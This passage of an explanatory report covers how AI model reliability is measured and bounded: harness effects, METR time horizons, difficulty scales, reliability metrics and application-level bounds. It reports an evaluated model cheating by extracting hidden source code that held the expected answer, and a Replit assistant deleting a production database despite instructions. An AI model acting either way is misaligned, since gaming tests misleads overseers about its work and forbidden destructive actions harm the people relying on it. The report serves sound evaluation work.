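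The average therefore depends on what people delegate. A team that gives its agents equal numbers of monitoring and code-writing tasks would succeed 52% of the time. If the team learns from the failures and delegates four monitoring tasks for every coding task, the rate rises to 68% with the same model. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed the tasks they delegate as the models improved. If staff now delegate harder work, the change could also hide progress.

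A high general score doesn't establish how well a model will do a particular employer's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks at Epoch AI, a research institute. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's own capabilities index. An employer with different tasks might reach a different verdict and even rank the models differently. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* notes that rankings of agents vary with the sample of tasks, the mix of difficulty, the running time and the judge.

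### The software around the model

A harness is the software that gives a model its task, carries out its actions and controls how much of its earlier work the model can see. Results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, show how much a harness can affect a model's score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports GPT-6 Astra's scores in two harnesses and at six levels of reasoning effort.

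| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies through the same interface. It uses the Provider Adapter to test what a model can do with the features its maker designed for it.

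Both are reasonable tests, but people easily mix up their results. News coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had made this comparison.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes Sol's low score to the official harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again at every move. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in higher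 scores, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra also support this explanation.

The conditions of a bound should therefore include the harness and its settings, just as they include the lens and its mounting for the railway camera. A supplier also can't test one level of reasoning effort and assume that higher levels are at least as good, because Astra scored twice as high in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort as with low effort.

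### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, expresses performance as the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate. A team there that included Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) defined the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take for tasks that a model completes half of the time. The evaluators time experts on a set of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a logistic curve like the one for the vehicle recogniser, with the logarithm of human time in place of distance:

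odds of success = (*H*/*t*)ᵏ

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *H* is the 50% horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Like a performance bound, a horizon gives a success rate under a stated condition, but it is an estimate with no safety margin. Most users also want a success rate above 50%.

The horizon can be far shorter at 80% success than at 50%. On the tasks METR used in 2025, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR figures quoted by a forum user in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These two values imply a *k* of about 0.81, and extending the same curve gives the last three rows of the table.

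| Success rate | Task length for GPT-5 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| 80% | 25 minutes | METR |
| 90% | 9 minutes | Extended curve |
| 95% | Just under 4 minutes | Extended curve |
| 99% | About 30 seconds | Extended curve |

The lengths shrink so quickly because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. If *k* were 3, the 80% horizon would be 86 minutes. Human time is probably only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a model, so the model fails some short tasks and completes some long ones, which flattens the curve.

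The 99% row is unreliable. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. By the binomial calculation, showing a 99% success rate at a single task length takes 299 tasks without a failure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses data that include only 228 tasks of all lengths.

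The 80% figure isn't an independent measurement either. METR (2026) points out that its curve has only two parameters, so better performance on long tasks can lower the 80% horizon. Suppose a new model matches GPT-5 on short tasks and does better on long ones, and its fitted curve has a 50% horizon of 3 hours and a *k* of 0.6 (invented values). Its 80% horizon is then 18 minutes, lower than GPT-5's 25, although it does no worse on any task. A buyer who needs 80% success should therefore look directly at the results on short tasks.

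Fithian replaced the straight line in the model with a flexible curve and found that task difficulty for AI hardly changes as the time a task takes humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. In the flat region, a small error in the measured success rate also changes the horizon a lot.

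The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with errors in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between people moved the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Changing the tasks also moves the horizons. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. Horizons are therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than of how long a task people can safely delegate to them.

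### Scoring a model that cheats

The largest disagreement over a horizon came from how attempts were scored. In its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The table shows how METR's estimate depends on how it scores such attempts.

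| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Its usual practice of counting cheating as failure is right for a buyer who wants working software, because a program that copies the expected answer from a test won't work for a customer. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR without data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about the horizon. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could break out of its restrictions has to look at the cheating itself, since finding and exploiting a bug is a relevant skill.

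Automatic scoring can overstate performance even when a model doesn't cheat. For example, code can pass every test and still be too untidy for a colleague to use. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when evaluators judged the whole result instead of running automated checks.

METR's newer evaluation addresses some of this. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models were still improving exponentially on some work but were weaker on work that required judgement. For instance, they were worse than people at scoring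 philosophical arguments.

Some commentators think horizons overstate what agents do at work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon for real tasks inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This evidence is relevant because it comes from actual use, but the same pattern could appear if staff delegated harder tasks as models improved.

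### The search for safe tasks

If models never failed on easy tasks, a supplier could use "easy" as the operating envelope. Lexin Zhou and others looked for such a safe region in a 2024 paper in *Nature*, using the models of that time, and found no level of difficulty low enough to be free of mistakes. A later paper by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, replaces the single idea of difficulty with 18 scales. Their method, ADeLe, works in four steps:

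1. *Rate the questions.* A language model follows written rubrics to rate what each question demands, from 0 (nothing) to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long the question is. The battery has 16,108 questions from 63 tasks.
2. *Test the model.* The evaluator runs the model on the battery.
3. *Estimate its abilities.* For each scale, the evaluator plots success against demand and derives an ability level.
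4. *Train a predictor.* A simple program learns to predict success from the 18 demand ratings and a further rating of how easily someone could guess the answer.

Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the question's demand on the second scale exceeds the model's ability. An average score would hide this, since the model's abilities exceed the demands on the other three scales.

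The length scale captures how a task can also become harder by having more parts, even if no single part is harder. If a model gets 99% of simple sums right and its errors are independent, it will get all of a set of ten right only about 90% of the time.

In tests with 15 language models, these predictions were better than those made directly from the text of the questions, particularly on new tasks and new benchmarks. This supports the idea that a written description of demands carries over to unfamiliar work. However, comparing predictors doesn't establish a bound on the failure rate, and the new benchmarks may still differ from a customer's questions.

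A supplier can combine the predictor with an ordinary test. It could define the envelope as all questions for which the predictor gives at least a 99% chance of success, then draw 299 new questions within that envelope from real use. If the model answers them all correctly, its failure rate within the envelope is at most 1% at 95% confidence, however accurate the predictor is. In operation, the same predictor serves as a runtime monitor that rejects questions outside the envelope. As with any monitor, the supplier must also state what share of questions it rejects.

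### Whether reliability rises with accuracy

A more accurate agent could still behave erratically. Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, measured this with twelve metrics in four groups.

| Dimension | What the metrics compare or count |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions and resources used across repeated runs |
| Robustness | Success after tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions |
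| Predictability | Match between confidence and success, separation of successes from failures, and a score that combines the two |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a violation of set rules, and severity of the violations |

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a study of 14 models and over 500 benchmark runs. The version Rabanser and colleagues later published covers 15 models. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and asked the agents afterwards how confident they were. The tasks came from GAIA, which has 165 tasks for a general assistant, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because the rest contain errors.

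Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much more than reliability did. Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their confidence matched their success rates better. But on GAIA they were no better at telling their successes from their failures, and some of the most recent were worse. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse with reworded instructions.

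Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways of solving a task. Another possible explanation is that an agent that fails a task every time gets a perfect consistency score on it, so a weak model can score high on the tasks it can't do.

Five runs also make agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with an 80% chance of success on each attempt has a true score of 0.36, but its expected score over five runs is 0.49. For an agent that succeeds half the time, the true score is 0 and the expected score is 0.2. This bias matters more for setting a minimum score in a contract than for comparing models.

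The benchmarks are too small to support strict limits on failure rates. Even an agent that completed all 26 customer-service tasks could have a failure rate of up to about 11% on similar tasks, at 95% confidence. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks, each run with one harness, cover a narrow part of what agents do, and that a language model judged the safety violations. Their finding that reliability lags behind accuracy is a convincing warning against inferring one from the other, but the gap could be much larger or smaller on other tasks.

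### Guarantees from mathematics

The US military's research agency DARPA wants to replace such case-by-case testing with theory. It objects that current evaluations give AI systems quizzes as if they were people. According to DARPA's *AIQ*, there is no reason to expect the same answers after even a simple rewording. The programme's announcement, DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), asks researchers for guarantees at three levels:

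- *Specific problems.* From a model's results on some test cases, the method predicts its results on others, to within 5% of the measured value.
- *Classes of problems.* The method predicts which responses will be correct across a whole region of related problems, defined by the abilities, problem types and domains involved.
- *Natural classes.* The method works backwards from a class of problems to the model or design that will do best on it. DARPA's example is whether Llama or Phi-2, two openly available models, would be better at logical reasoning.

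DARPA divided the programme into two 18-month phases and told bidders to budget for a start in January 2025. On that schedule, work on combined classes and model designs began in mid-2026.

The software company Kitware has a $3.7 million contract to test other teams' theories. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes its toolkit, MAGNET, which compares each theory's predictions with the results of full-scale models, including on difficult problems from outside the original domain. Kitware has also designed evaluation cards that record the claims about a system and the constraints on those claims, as a "contract" between developers and evaluators. A 2025 NeurIPS workshop accepted its paper on this work. These tools are useful for checking guarantees, but Kitware's announcement reports no measured accuracy for any team's predictions.

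Meeting DARPA's target for specific problems would help more with choosing a model than with limiting its failures. If the 5% means percentage points, a model predicted to be 98% accurate could be only 93% accurate, and so fail 7% of the time instead of 2%. Better mathematics also can't remove the need for assumptions about how a model will be used. Garg and colleagues' proof that unlabelled inputs alone don't determine accuracy after a shift also applies to language models.

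### Bounding one application

A buyer can avoid most of these problems by asking for a bound on an application instead of the model. Suppose an insurer uses a language model to find the date of the accident in claim letters. The insurer fixes the model version, prompt, harness, effort level and scoring rule. The envelope is typed English letters of up to four pages, and a random sample of recent letters supplies the operational profile. If the application gets 8 of 1,000 letters wrong, its failure rate is at most about 1.4% at 95% confidence. A new version requires a new test, as with the camera, and so does a new prompt.

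The acceptable limit depends on whether a person checks the answers before they take effect. The Princeton researchers call checked use augmentation and unchecked use automation. An agent that is right 90% of the time may be suitable for augmentation but inadequate for automation. Users often fail to notice wrong answers, so the insurer should test people and software together before it counts the checking as reducing risk.

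Users can easily make requests outside the envelope through a chat window. Suppose 5% of requests ask for something else, such as whether the policy covers the damage. The insurer never tested the system on such questions, so it has to count them all as failures, as in the stop-sign calculation. The limit then rises from 1.4% to (0.95 × 1.4%) + 5%, or about 6.3%. A filter that catches 80% of these requests would lower it to about 2.3%, but the insurer can measure the filter only on the kinds of request it has thought of.

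Replacing the chat window with a form that accepts one letter and returns one date is simpler and more reliable. Staff can still upload the wrong document, but they can no longer ask about coverage. The insurer gives up the flexibility that many customers want from a general-purpose model, but it can add coverage questions later as a separate application with its own test set and limit.

Agents need limits on their actions as well. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the company Replit that deleted a production database although its instructions forbade this. Withdrawing an agent's permission to delete data prevents such deletions even if the agent ignores its instructions. If the permissions are correct, the insurer needs no statistics to show that the agent can't delete the database, but it still needs them for mistakes the agent can make with its remaining permissions, such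 as paying the wrong claim.

### Showing that a model cannot do something

Regulators and developers sometimes ask whether a model is incapable of something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer network. A bound on a fixed application doesn't answer this, because other people can use the same model with other prompts and tools. A test score is a lower limit on what the model can do, apart from sampling error and any points gained through cheating or leaked answers. For example, Sol's 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games seemed to show a lack of ability, but the score rose after OpenAI changed two settings.

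A negative result is weaker still when an attacker can try repeatedly. If a model fails in all of 299 independent attempts to break into a test network, its success rate with the harness tested is at most 1% at 95% confidence. But an attacker who can try 300 times with a success rate of 1% has about a 95% chance of getting in at least once. The evaluator therefore has to set the maximum acceptable success rate per attempt according to how many attempts an attacker could make, and the result still applies only to the harness tested.

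Evaluators need other evidence to argue that a capability is absent. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. It did not use the 11.3-hour horizon, which it considered unreliable. An evaluator can strengthen such an argument by trying several harnesses, giving the model the best available tools and having specialists look for better prompts. If none of this raises the score much, a hidden ability becomes less likely, but evaluators still cannot state a confidence level for results with harnesses they haven't tried.
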